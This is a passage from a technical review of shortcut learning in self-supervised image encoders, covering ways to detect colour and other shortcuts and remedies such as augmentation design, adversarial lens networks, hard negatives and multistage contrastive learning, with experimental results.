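Mustapha and colleagues looked for a way to choose the number of clusters without training an encoder for every setting. For SVHN, they measured the initial alignment between the first clusters and the true classes, using 100 random starts for each setting. The median alignment was below 0.08 with 10 or 50 clusters and above 0.1 with 100 or 500. After training, accuracy ranged from about 20% to 40% with 10 or 50 clusters and from 25% to 60% with 100 or 500. The method still requires labels to measure the alignment.

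### Search for shortcuts that nobody has recorded

All the tests above need someone to name the possible shortcut. The simplest way to find candidates is to look at images from each cluster, and a few are often enough. If 90% of a cluster is red, a random sample of nine will contain at least eight red images about 77% of the time, compared with 2% if half the cluster is red. Images nearest the centre may be unusually uniform, so the sample should include random members as well.

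People can't see every shortcut, however. Compression and camera traces are largely invisible, so a cluster based on them could look like a random mixture.

Explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, can help find visible shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues used them to discover that CLIP relies on logos. But Adebayo and colleagues found them much less useful to people who don't know what to look for. They asked 200 participants to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready for use) to 5 (definitely ready), with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Among participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any. After a warning, only one method lowered the median to 2, and it measures how strongly a network responds to concepts the user has named.

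The maps also often highlighted a hospital tag when the network did not rely on it. They did not reliably reveal a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But even if a map contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, group images using maps of where a classifier relies on shortcut evidence, which can make patterns easier to see. Their method needs a second network trained to predict the suspected attribute, so it can locate only known shortcuts.

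Another approach is to test the encoder on several very different tasks. Caron and colleagues added image retrieval to their tests because the usual benchmarks measured mainly whether features distinguished classes. A useful set of tasks might include recognising objects, estimating depth, counting and finding another photograph of the same item. Uneven results can reveal that the encoder is missing something, but they don't identify the feature that took its place. For example, Assran and colleagues' encoders lost accuracy on ImageNet but not on depth estimation.

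### Automated searches

Recent methods try to find shortcuts without attribute labels. Chen, Li and Peng train a second network to break a vision transformer's calculations into simpler features, many of which people can recognise from the images that activate them. For a chosen class, they look for features that strongly influence the transformer's output but rarely appear in images of that class. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had also identified as shortcuts.

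The researchers give only those two examples of successful discovery, so the method's success rate is unknown. They have better evidence that the networks rely on the features. Across 50 ImageNet classes, removing the ten features with the strongest connections lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while removing random features did not lower it. The effect was smaller for DINO, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. On Waterbirds, removing features linked to the background raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, but the researchers had already sorted the training images by background.

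The method can also miss colour shortcuts, because it treats a feature as a genuine part of the class if the feature is both influential and common in images of that class. Redness would pass that test for fire engines, even if the network ignored their shape.

Other methods look for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups misclassified images and describes each group with keywords. The usual measure of success is Precision@10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to an error group the researchers already know. *CB-SLICE* scored higher than k-means and several specialised methods on this measure, but a high score doesn't show how many shortcuts a method misses. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers tend to avoid recall, the share of a true group that a method finds, because a method may split or merge the true groups. These methods also need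 labels to identify the classifier's mistakes.

*Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes X-Cluster, a system that needs no labels. It captions each image, then gives the captions to a language model, which proposes ways to group the images, such as by location or mood. Measured against human labels, its clustering accuracy averaged 61.8% across six collections and was 64.9% on Clevr-4. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose whichever of three levels of detail fitted the labels best.

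X-Cluster also found biases in 1,800 AI-generated portraits of people in nine occupations, such as a tendency to give chief executives a particular hair colour. In a study with 54 participants, the direction it reported for a bias matched the participants' judgement 72.3% of the time.

X-Cluster examines only the images, so it can't show by itself that an encoder uses a shortcut. But a tester could treat its groups as recorded attributes and compare them with the encoder's clusters. This would work only for features that appear in the captions. The system also discards some proposed groupings as irrelevant. Liu and colleagues give "High resolution" as an example, although resolution can mislead a classifier.

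## Removing the shortcut from the input

The most direct way to stop an encoder from grouping images by colour is to change the images it learns from. Researchers can remove the colour, vary it at random, or train a second network to hide whatever makes the proxy task easy. Any of these changes can also remove information that a downstream task needs.

### Greyscale and random colours

Greyscale conversion removes hue completely. A common formula gives each pixel the brightness $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are its red, green and blue values. A red pixel (200, 0, 0) and a dark green one (0, 102, 0) both have a brightness of about 60, so a network can't use colour to tell a red berry from the leaves behind it. Differences in brightness remain and can still act as a shortcut. DeepCluster's Sobel filter also removes the brightness of uniform areas.

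Random colour changes, as in SimCLR, leave colour in the images but make it a poor clue for matching views. Write an image as $(c, h)$, where $c$ is its content and $h$ its colour. The encoder $f$ matches every pair of views perfectly only if

$$f(c, h_1) = f(c, h_2)$$

for all colours $h_1$ and $h_2$ that the alterations can produce, which means that it ignores colour. The same reasoning applies to anything else that varies between views. Choosing the alterations therefore amounts to deciding which properties of an image are irrelevant. Real encoders don't reach this limit, partly because methods such as SimCLR apply the loss to the output of a projection head that users later discard.

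Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect with rotation. They trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier on its features to predict which of four orientations an image had. The classifier was 61.1% accurate. When they added random rotation to MoCo's training views, its accuracy fell to 43.3% (chance is 25%). Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

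They then rotated both views of each image by the same angle, so rotation no longer varied within a pair. Accuracy at predicting the angle rose only to 45.5%. Keeping a feature constant between views lets the encoder use that feature but doesn't force it to.

### Clusters that ignore colour

Clustering methods can use the same idea. Cho, Mall and colleagues (2021), in *PiCIE*, applied it to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of a photograph as grass, sky, person and so on. They started from a version of DeepCluster that clusters pixels instead of whole images. Their method works as follows:

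1. Make two randomly recoloured copies of each photograph.
2. Compute a representation $z$ for every pixel in each copy.
3. Run k-means separately on the two sets of pixels, which gives each pixel two pseudo-labels, $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$, and gives two sets of centroids, $\mu^{(1)}$ and $\mu^{(2)}$.
4. Train the network so that each pixel's representation fits its own copy's clusters and also those of the other copy.

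The second part of step 4 has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \ell\left(z^{(1)}, y^{(2)}, \mu^{(2)}\right) + \ell\left(z^{(2)}, y^{(1)}, \mu^{(1)}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is small when a representation is much closer to the centroid of its pseudo-label than to the other centroids. If a patch of grass is yellowish in one copy and bluish in the other, clusters based on those tints would disagree, and the loss would rise.

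On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 27 categories, matching the recoloured copies raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 39.3% to 42.6% but left the mean intersection over union at 9.8. That score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The gain in accuracy therefore probably came from categories that cover large areas, such as sky.

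Cropping and flipping the images, and requiring the labels to move with them, helped more, raising accuracy to 48.1% and the overlap score to 13.8. The method still sometimes confused snow with sky. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from scratch, because Cho and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

### Keeping colour in part of the representation

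An encoder that ignores colour should be worse at distinguishing species that differ mainly in colour. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) reports this effect for flowers, where strong colour changes left less colour information in the representations and lowered accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid the loss with a method called leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC). It keeps the random colour changes but adds a second projection head in which colour matters. If the training alterations are recolouring and rotation, LooC might make a main view of a daisy photograph with an orange tint and a quarter turn. It also makes one view with the same tint but a new angle, one with the same angle but a new tint, and one with a new tint and a new angle.

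In the ordinary head, the main view must match the view with both chosen afresh. In the colour head it must match the view with the same tint, $k_{\text{tint}}$, and the other views of the same daisy count as wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{colour}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_{\text{tint}}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q \cdot k_j/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q \cdot k^-/\tau)} .$$

Here $q$ is the main view's output in the colour head, $k_j$ runs over the other views of the daisy, including $k_{\text{tint}}$, and $k^-$ runs over views of other photographs. Content alone can't separate the views of one daisy, so the encoder has to record their colours. The ordinary head still requires the encoder to find features that recolouring doesn't change.

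These are the accuracies of linear classifiers on the frozen encoders, in per cent. The flower classifiers had ten labelled examples of each kind.

| Method | 1,010 species | 200 birds | 102 flowers | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo with colour changes | 36.2 | 36.7 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| LooC, colour head | 41.2 | 40.1 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| LooC, colour and rotation heads | 44.0 | 39.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

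The colour head added 5.0 points on species and 3.4 on birds, which is a rough measure of how much accuracy had been lost by training with ordinary colour changes. It hardly helped with flowers, where we might expect colour to matter most. LooC also trains on an extra view of each photograph, which could explain some of the gain. The extra view can't have a large general benefit, though, because accuracy on ImageNet classes barely changed.

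Xiao and colleagues also tried a simpler design, which left the main view unaltered and changed only one property in each of the others. When that property was colour, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell to 74.9%. They concluded that the main view's unaltered colours made it too easy to pick out the right photograph. Training can safely preserve colour information only if the encoder can't use it to solve the whole task.

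### Changing the light instead of the colour

Standard colour changes can turn a yellow flower green. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, proposed changing only the colour of the light, as happens between a lamp-lit room and a cloudy day. They draw a temperature $T$ between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and use Planck's law for the light that a perfectly black object gives off at that temperature:

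$$\sigma_T(\lambda) = \frac{2\pi h c^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)} - 1\right)} .$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $c$ the speed of light, and $h$ and $k$ are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. Low temperatures give reddish light and high ones bluish light. The method converts the spectrum into multipliers for red, green and blue, applies them to every pixel, and then adjusts brightness and contrast. With multipliers of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, a white petal (200, 200, 200) becomes (200, 160, 120), which is tinted orange, while a blue one (60, 80, 200) becomes (60, 64, 120), which is still blue. The encoder learns to ignore the colour of the light but can still use the colour of the petal.

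Zini and colleagues first trained SimSiam, a method that matches views of an image without comparing them with other images, on CIFAR-100's 32-pixel-wide photographs. Compared with no colour changes, the standard ones raised accuracy on CIFAR-100's classes from 41.9% to 59.9% but lowered it on flowers from 36.5% to 30.0%. Planckian jitter had the highest accuracy on flowers, 42.8%, but its 47.3% on CIFAR-100 lacked most of the gain from the standard changes.

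Random greyscale conversion seemed to cause nearly all of that trade-off, but a repeat on slightly larger images didn't support this. In the original experiment, the other standard changes without greyscale gave 42.0% on objects and 37.0% on flowers, almost the same as no colour changes at all. In the repeat, greyscale contributed only 1.5 points of a 6.1-point gain on objects, and the standard colour changes raised accuracy on flowers from 37.7% to 46.3% but lowered it on textures from 35.8% to 26.0%. Whether colour changes raise or lower accuracy, and by how much, depends on the images and the task.

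In a larger test, Zini and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 224 pixels. They also joined the representations of two encoders, one trained with each kind of colour change. As a control for the extra encoder, they joined two that were both trained with standard changes. The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Training | Birds | Vegetables and fruit | Textures | Social events | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
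| Standard colour changes | 54.5 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 93.2 |
| Planckian jitter | 56.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 60.0 | 90.3 |
| Two standard encoders | 56.2 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 93.1 |
| One encoder of each type | 60.7 | 74.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 94.0 |

At this size the standard encoder is better at flowers, probably because petals and leaves have visible shapes and textures. Blurring the test images by shrinking them to 64 pixels and enlarging them again lowered the standard encoder's accuracy on flowers from 91.9% to 49.2%, and the Planckian encoder's from 89.2% to 70.1%. Turning the test images grey instead lowered the standard encoder's accuracy by only about three points, but the Planckian encoder's fell from 89.0% to 21.4%. The milder colour changes used in its training had preserved colour information so well that the classifier depended on it.

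The pair with one encoder of each type did best on all five collections. It beat the pair of standard encoders by 0.9 to 7.0 points, so the two encoders had learned different things. Using a pair requires training and running two networks.

Deciding whether to remove colour may be harder for stained tissue than for flowers or birds, because colours that help to identify disease can also reveal which hospital an image came from. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Zini and colleagues tested tissue, so their results don't show how much accuracy an encoder would lose there by ignoring colour.

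### Different alterations, different clusters

Clusters can be even more sensitive to these choices than linear classifiers. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on handwritten MNIST digits with two sets of alterations, then used k-means to sort each set of representations into ten clusters.

One set of augmentations consisted of padding, colour inversion, rotation and cropping. Its clusters followed the digits, with an adjusted mutual information (AMI) of 0.83. AMI resembles NMI but subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The other set used vertical flips, rotation, cropping and the erasing of random patches, and its AMI was only 0.37. Its clusters were still fairly distinct, but they reflected features of the handwriting, such as the thickness and flow of the lines. A linear classifier trained with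 digit labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the first representation and 62.1% on the second, so the second gave less weight to information about the digits and had also lost much of it.

The same thing happened with microscope images of untreated cells and cells treated with the drug nocodazole. When the alterations included random cropping, four clusters of these images mostly reflected the number and size of the cells in each image. With a fixed crop around the central cell, the clusters picked out two of the three cell shapes that the drug produces, but also split the untreated cells in two.

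Bendidi and colleagues then trained one network on both sets of alterations, with a separate loss for each. Two clusters now separated treated from untreated cells with an AMI of 0.51 for nocodazole, compared with 0.39 for a network pretrained with labels. Results for two other drugs were similar. Nobody had to label individual images, but someone had to know which differences between cells mattered across the whole collection. The researchers therefore describe the choice of alterations as a weak form of supervision.

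Average accuracy can hide the effects of that judgement. Bendidi and colleagues found that changing the strength of an alteration to ordinary photographs barely affected overall accuracy, but raised accuracy for some classes and lowered it for others. Small crops made an encoder better at recognising caterpillars, which have a distinctive texture, and worse at recognising crocodiles. Changing the strength of the hue shifts produced many such trade-offs among CIFAR-100's classes.

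### Training a network to hide shortcuts

All these methods require a person to guess what the shortcut is. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, by Minderer and colleagues, describes a way to find it automatically. The method assumes that a feature which makes the proxy task easy will also be easy for an adversary to attack. The adversary is a small image-editing network called the *lens*, with about a sixth as many parameters as the encoder.

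1. The lens $G$ makes an edited copy $G(x_i)$ of each training image $x_i$.
2. The encoder $f$ tries to solve the proxy task on the edited image, for which the correct answer is $y_i$.
3. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the proxy loss $\ell$, and adjusts the lens to raise it while changing the image as little as possible.
4. After training, the encoder processes each image twice, once edited and once unedited, and the user joins the two representations.

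The lens minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\sum_i \ell\left(f(G(x_i)),\, y_i\right) + \lambda \sum_i \left\| x_i - G(x_i) \right\|_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards the lens for the encoder's mistakes, and the second penalises the squared change in each pixel value. In another version, the lens pushes the encoder towards the answer with the lowest predicted probability. Hiding a watermark by changing 3,000 pixel values by 0.3 each gives a penalty of 270, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Shifting all 150,528 values in an image 224 pixels wide by 0.1 gives a penalty of about 1,505. The penalty therefore favours local edits over a change in the colour of the whole image.

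To test the lens, Minderer and colleagues added shortcuts to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained encoders to predict which way up the images were. When a small arrow indicated the answer, the encoder's features gave 17.8% accuracy in identifying objects. With the lens, accuracy was 76.8%, close to the 81.8% of an encoder trained without the arrow.

The main experiments used four proxy tasks on ImageNet. These are the linear probe accuracies for ImageNet's classes, in per cent, and the main changes the lens made.

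| Proxy task | Without lens | With lens | Main edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell how far an image has been rotated | 46.6 | 48.6 | Heads, feet, text and watermarks |
| Match altered copies of an image (Exemplar) | 43.7 | 46.1 | Colour of the whole image |
| Tell where one patch lies relative to another | 40.2 | 42.1 | Colour fringes along edges |
| Solve a jigsaw of nine patches | 37.2 | 40.9 | Colours near the image borders |

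Accuracy on Places205, a collection of scenes, rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points. The Exemplar result is the most relevant to grouping by colour. The lens changed the colour of the whole image despite the penalty, so the task was evidently easy to solve by matching each image's dominant colour. On that task, the lens alone also worked better than random greyscale conversion or the two combined.

The gains are modest. A simpler attack, which moves each pixel in the direction that most increases the loss, achieved more than half of the ImageNet gain on three of the four tasks. The reported accuracy is also the best from training with five values of $\lambda$, and choosing the best one requires labels.

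Minderer and colleagues join the features from the edited and unedited images to keep information that a downstream task might need, rather than to improve the score. The downstream task is usually unknown during training, so nobody can be sure that a shortcut is useless. A dog's eyes make it easy to see which way up a photograph is, but they also help to identify the dog. Even a watermark is useful if the task is to detect watermarks. Minderer and colleagues therefore define a shortcut only by how easily it solves the proxy task.

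They say this ensures that removing shortcuts never reduces the information in the representation. That claim is too strong, because one encoder produces both sets of features. In the Exemplar task, the encoder trained only on edited images because memory was limited, so it may never have learned to represent what the lens had removed. The edited features alone beat those of an ordinary encoder by 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet, so most of the benefit didn't depend on joining the two sets.

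The lens did not improve SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet. It mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, and SimCLR already used similar alterations chosen by hand. But the lens raised SimCLR's average score after fine-tuning on 19 varied tasks from 48.8 to 51.5. Most of the gain came from tasks about the structure of a scene, such as its layout, while the average on natural photographs fell by 1.1 points.

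Keshav and Delattre first trained a jigsaw network on intact patches, then cropped the patches more and more as training went on, so that the network could learn from the detail before cropping removed it. They reported faster learning on the downstream task, but only in a small experiment with ten classes.

### Colour changes in current encoders

DINOv3's training recipe still includes colour changes. Siméoni and colleagues describe the crops in their paper but leave the other settings to the published code. *Growing to See* (2026), which trains a smaller network with DINOv3's public ImageNet recipe, lists random colour changes, greyscale conversion, blurring and solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixels.

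This hasn't stopped DINOv3 from recognising flowers and birds. With a linear probe, it scores 99.7% on the same set of 102 flower species and 92.4% on 200 bird species. Encoders trained on captions score between 99.5% and 99.7% on the flowers, so a loss of accuracy would be hard to detect on that test. A high score also doesn't show that DINOv3 uses colour, since shape and texture may be enough in sharp photographs.

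Some specialised encoders use milder colour changes. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) shifts hue by at most 0.03 of the colour wheel (about 11 degrees), compared with 0.1 (36 degrees) in the MoCo settings that Xiao and colleagues used. Pure yellow stays close to yellow under the milder setting but can become orange or yellow-green under the stronger one. The recipe also slightly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, and doesn't list greyscale conversion.

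*Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) goes further and lists neither hue shifts nor greyscale conversion among its image alterations. Its version of DINO changes brightness and contrast, and sometimes blurs or solarises the images. Leaving out the colour changes may have little to do with preserving colour, because many microscope images record only light intensity.

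## Changing the objective, the comparisons or the labels

Researchers can also change the encoder's training task instead of the images. With a contrastive loss, they can start by changing the comparison images. If a red car is compared only with other red cars, the encoder can't use colour to find the matching image.

### Harder comparisons

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson and colleagues tried two ways of making training concentrate on such competitors: lowering the temperature $\tau$, and sampling more *hard negatives*, comparison images that the encoder currently represents as similar to the image being matched.

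Suppose an encoder relies on colour, so that an image of a red car has similarity 0.9 with other red images and 0.1 with blue ones. Each red image then counts $e^{0.8/\tau}$ times as much as each blue one in the denominator of the InfoNCE loss, which is about 5 times as much at $\tau = 0.5$ and almost 9 million times as much at $\tau = 0.05$. At the lower temperature, the loss in effect compares the car only with other red images.

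On Trifeature, whose drawings have independent shapes, colours and textures, encoders trained with a high temperature and easy comparisons represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Encoders trained with a low temperature and hard negatives represented shape and texture better but colour worse.

Proposition 2 of the paper explains the loss of colour. Suppose that all the images in each comparison, including the two matching views, have the same colour. Under the same assumptions as Proposition 1, every encoder with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss then suppresses colour. This is a stronger result than Proposition 1, under which such an encoder may suppress a feature but need not. To tell red images apart, the encoder spreads them evenly over the whole sphere, and it does the same with blue images. Red and blue images therefore have the same distribution of representations, which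 is the definition of suppression. Real training only approximates the same-colour condition, because a batch still contains other colours.

Lowering the temperature sometimes improves accuracy on one feature without reducing it on another. *Learning the Unlearned*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports SimCLR's accuracy on Trifeature at three temperatures. Accuracy on colour was 100% at all three, while accuracy on shape rose from 44% at a temperature of 0.5 to 81% at 0.25, then fell to 66% at 0.1. On portraits of celebrities, the lowest temperature was best for all three features tested (black hair, smiling and gender). Tuning the temperature is therefore worthwhile, but choosing the best value requires labels.

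### Comparing frames of the same video

Proposition 2 can also be useful when the comparisons share an unwanted feature. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman applied this idea to networks that can predict later video frames by copying a fixed background. These networks usually compare the correct frame with frames from other videos. Gulati and Nemenman instead took the comparison frames from the same video. All the frames then had the same background, so it no longer helped identify the correct one.

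The tests used simulated videos of a randomly moving dot and real footage of a swinging pendulum, with added noise that stayed fixed throughout each video. With the usual comparisons, a probe's error in locating the dot or pendulum rose towards the level of guessing as the noise got stronger. With comparisons from the same video, the error stayed close to that of a network trained with labels. When the network represented each pendulum frame with only two numbers, the usual training grouped frames by video, while the new training arranged them in a ring by the pendulum's angle.

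The method needs each video to show a wide range of positions. It worked least well when the noise changed slowly, over about the length of a video. It would probably also suppress useful features that stay constant within a video. If each video showed one animal, for example, Proposition 2 suggests that the encoder would lose information about the species along with the background.

Removing one shortcut this way can expose another. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a language model with 125 million parameters, split into two blocks that used an InfoNCE loss to predict their own later activations. When the comparisons came from the same text, the blocks could solve the task from each word's position alone. Taking comparisons from the same position in other texts made position useless, but the blocks could then solve the task by recognising the document,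 still without having to predict what came next.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted to improve shape and texture without losing colour. Their method, implicit feature modification, makes the comparisons harder by altering the representations instead of choosing different images:

1. Encode an image as $v$, its partner as $v^+$ and the comparison images as $v_1^-, \dots, v_m^-$, all of length 1.
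2. Find the changes to $v^+$ and to each $v_i^-$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that raise the loss most.
3. Calculate the loss again with the altered representations.
4. Train the encoder on the average of the ordinary loss and the altered one.

The second step needs no search. The gradient of the loss with respect to each $v_i^-$ points along $v$, and the gradient with respect to $v^+$ points the opposite way. The most damaging change therefore moves every comparison image towards $v$ by $\varepsilon$ and moves the partner away by $\varepsilon$. Write $s^+$ for the partner's original similarity to $v$, and $s_i$ for that of comparison image $i$. The altered loss is then

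$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(s_i - s^+ + 2\varepsilon)/\tau}\right).$$

Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and three other images have similarity 0.1, with $\tau = 0.1$. The ordinary loss is about 0.001, so learning another feature can barely reduce it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the altered loss is about 0.007, so learning another feature can reduce it more.

But the formula only requires the partner's similarity score to exceed the other images' scores by an extra $2\varepsilon$, whichever feature the encoder uses. An encoder with a sufficiently detailed shortcut may be able to meet that requirement without learning anything new.

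On Trifeature, the method improved accuracy on shape, texture and colour at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tested. The gains on photographs were small. With 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo-v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On smaller collections, training on the altered loss alone averaged 76.0%, against 75.9% for ordinary training, so the benefit came from combining the altered and ordinary losses.

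Robinson and colleagues also tested it on lung scans from COPDGene, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, to predict breathing measurements and the severity of symptoms. For one measurement of how much air a patient can blow out, the share of variance the representation explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615. The other results were mixed. They write that two values of $\varepsilon$ improved every task, but their table shows small losses on some measures for both values.

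The method adds almost no computation and takes two lines of code. It works only with InfoNCE-type losses because it relies on the form of their gradients.

### Larger representations

A larger representation has room for more features. Xue and colleagues proved that enlarging the representation removes one kind of feature suppression in linear encoders, but not the kind that occurs when each picture's background identifies it.

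Their experiments with random bits show diminishing returns from widening the network. On CIFAR-10 with two random bits, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 34.4% to 72.0% when they increased the network's width setting from 4 to 64, and to 76.7% when they doubled it to 128. But two bits are a weak shortcut, and a larger representation didn't solve the problem in the MNIST test with 15 bits.

### Comparing images within a cluster

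Zhang and colleagues use clusters to find out what an encoder has learned, then train another encoder to learn something else. Their method, multistage contrastive learning, works as follows:

1. Train an encoder with an ordinary contrastive loss.
2. Sort its representations into clusters with k-means.
3. Train a new encoder, comparing each image only with others from its own cluster.
4. Cluster the new representations too, and in the next stage compare only images that were in the same cluster every time.
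5. Join the representations from all the encoders.

If the first encoder groups images by colour, the second has to tell apart images of similar colours. By Proposition 2, the second encoder may then lose colour information, so the last step keeps the earlier encoders. On Trifeature, images with the most similar representations shared mainly a colour in the first stage, a texture in the second and a shape in the third.

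Zhang and colleagues compared three stages of their method with SimCLR and three other remedies: implicit feature modification, a temperature schedule that varies $\tau$ during training, and feature dropout, which alters the input images to break whichever features the encoder is using. The table shows linear probe accuracies in per cent. The last two columns are for images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with a digit in a fourth channel.

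| Method | Trifeature shape | Trifeature colour | Smiling (portraits) | Photograph | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81 | 100 | 75 | 29 | 98 |
| Implicit feature modification | 99 | 100 | 70 | 11 | 99 |
| Temperature schedule | 93 | 100 | 65 | 9 | 99 |
| Feature dropout | 75 | 78 | 89 | 78 | 86 |
| Multistage learning | 100 | 100 | 79 | 87 | 99 |

Implicit feature modification fixed the failure to learn shape, but accuracy on the photograph stayed near chance. Feature dropout raised accuracy on the photograph above chance but lowered it on the digit and the colour. Multistage learning was the only method that matched or beat SimCLR on every feature tested.

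It also used three encoders, so its representation was three times as large. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the larger size wasn't the main reason for its success. With only two clusters per stage, the encoders failed to learn the photograph for several stages, and joining them barely helped. At stage 5 the new encoder suddenly learned it, and the joint accuracy jumped. With more clusters the change came earlier, as we would expect if the success came mainly from choosing comparison images within clusters.

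The method multiplies the computation needed for training and requires a large collection of images. Three stages with five clusters each can divide the images into $5^3 = 125$ groups, and each group has to fill a batch. For Trifeature's 100,000 images, that limits the batch to 800 images.

Zhang and colleagues also applied three more stages of training to CLIP and tested it on MMVP, where a model must match similar photographs, such as a rabbit facing left and one facing right, to the correct descriptions. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. The test is small, with apparently 15 items in each of nine categories, and accuracy on orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The new stages also used 12 million captioned images. Zhang and colleagues didn't train CLIP on them in the ordinary way for comparison, so the new captions may account for some of the gain.

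### More data or better contrasts

Adding training examples that contain a feature does not always make an encoder learn it. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied a network that learns to match sounds with their captions. Adding a large amount of speech to its training data raised its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in voices from 34.8% to 21.1%.

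Tonmoy then tried to restore emotion with two more collections. In the first, CREMA-D, 91 actors speak the same 12 sentences in six emotions. The second was four times as large, and every caption in it mentioned an emotion or a sound such as laughter. The network made about the same number of passes through each collection.

| Further training | Clips | Emotion | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1% | 89.4% |
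| CREMA-D | 7,442 | 50.8% | 84.5% |
| Captions that mention emotion | 29,428 | 21.0% | 92.9% |

The likely explanation is which features the network needed to tell the examples apart. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, the ducks are usually enough to identify the right recording. In CREMA-D, many clips contain the same sentence, so the network has to use tone of voice.

To test this explanation, Tonmoy kept the larger collection's recordings but replaced its 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice. Accuracy on emotion rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs of each, while accuracy on keywords fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. Putting clips with similar scenes in the same batch didn't help. Accuracy on emotion was 22.2% with these batches and 23.1% with random ones. The captions in the batches of similar scenes still differed in small details,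 which were apparently enough to tell them apart.

Tonmoy acknowledges that the new captions are close to class labels, so part of the gain may come from simpler supervision. But Tonmoy derived them from emotion words already in the original captions, so they added no new information about the recordings. The size of the effect is less certain, because the main emotion test uses actors speaking matched sentences, much like CREMA-D. On a collection that includes improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

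### Replacing the contrastive loss

Researchers can replace the loss instead of changing the comparisons. *Zero-Flow Encoders*, by Wang and colleagues, gives one reason to do so. When SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10 photographs that each had a different random patch in the corner, its loss quickly fell almost to zero because each patch identified its image.

Their alternative requires the representation of one view to keep everything in that view that helps to predict the other. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two views, the condition is

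$$p(Z_1 \mid Z_2) = p(Z_1 \mid f(Z_2)).$$

Encoding a patch alone can't satisfy this requirement. If the second view shows a car, the car also helps predict the pixels of the first view, so the representation has to encode it too.

To check whether two distributions are equal, Wang and colleagues use a simple symmetry. Draw $X$ from one and $X'$ from the other, independently, and consider

$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[X' - X \;\middle|\; \tfrac{1}{2}(X + X') = z\right].$$

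If $X$ and $X'$ have the same distribution, knowing their average $z$ doesn't help to tell which is larger, so the expected difference $v(z)$ is zero. Wang and colleagues prove the converse, that the distributions are equal if $v(z)$ is zero for every $z$. They extend the result to the condition on views, then train one network to estimate the expected difference and the encoder to bring it to zero.

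They tested the method on photographs with a random patch covering a ninth of each image. These are linear probe accuracies, in per cent.

| Encoder | STL-10, original | STL-10, with patch | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

The patch reduced SimCLR's accuracy to chance but had little effect on the zero-flow encoder or the masked autoencoder. On the original photographs, however, the zero-flow encoder was about 20 points behind SimCLR on STL-10 and less than half as accurate on ImageNet. The masked autoencoder was more accurate than the zero-flow encoder, though it used a different type of network. All the ImageNet scores are very low by current standards, partly because SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder had only three convolutional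 layers.

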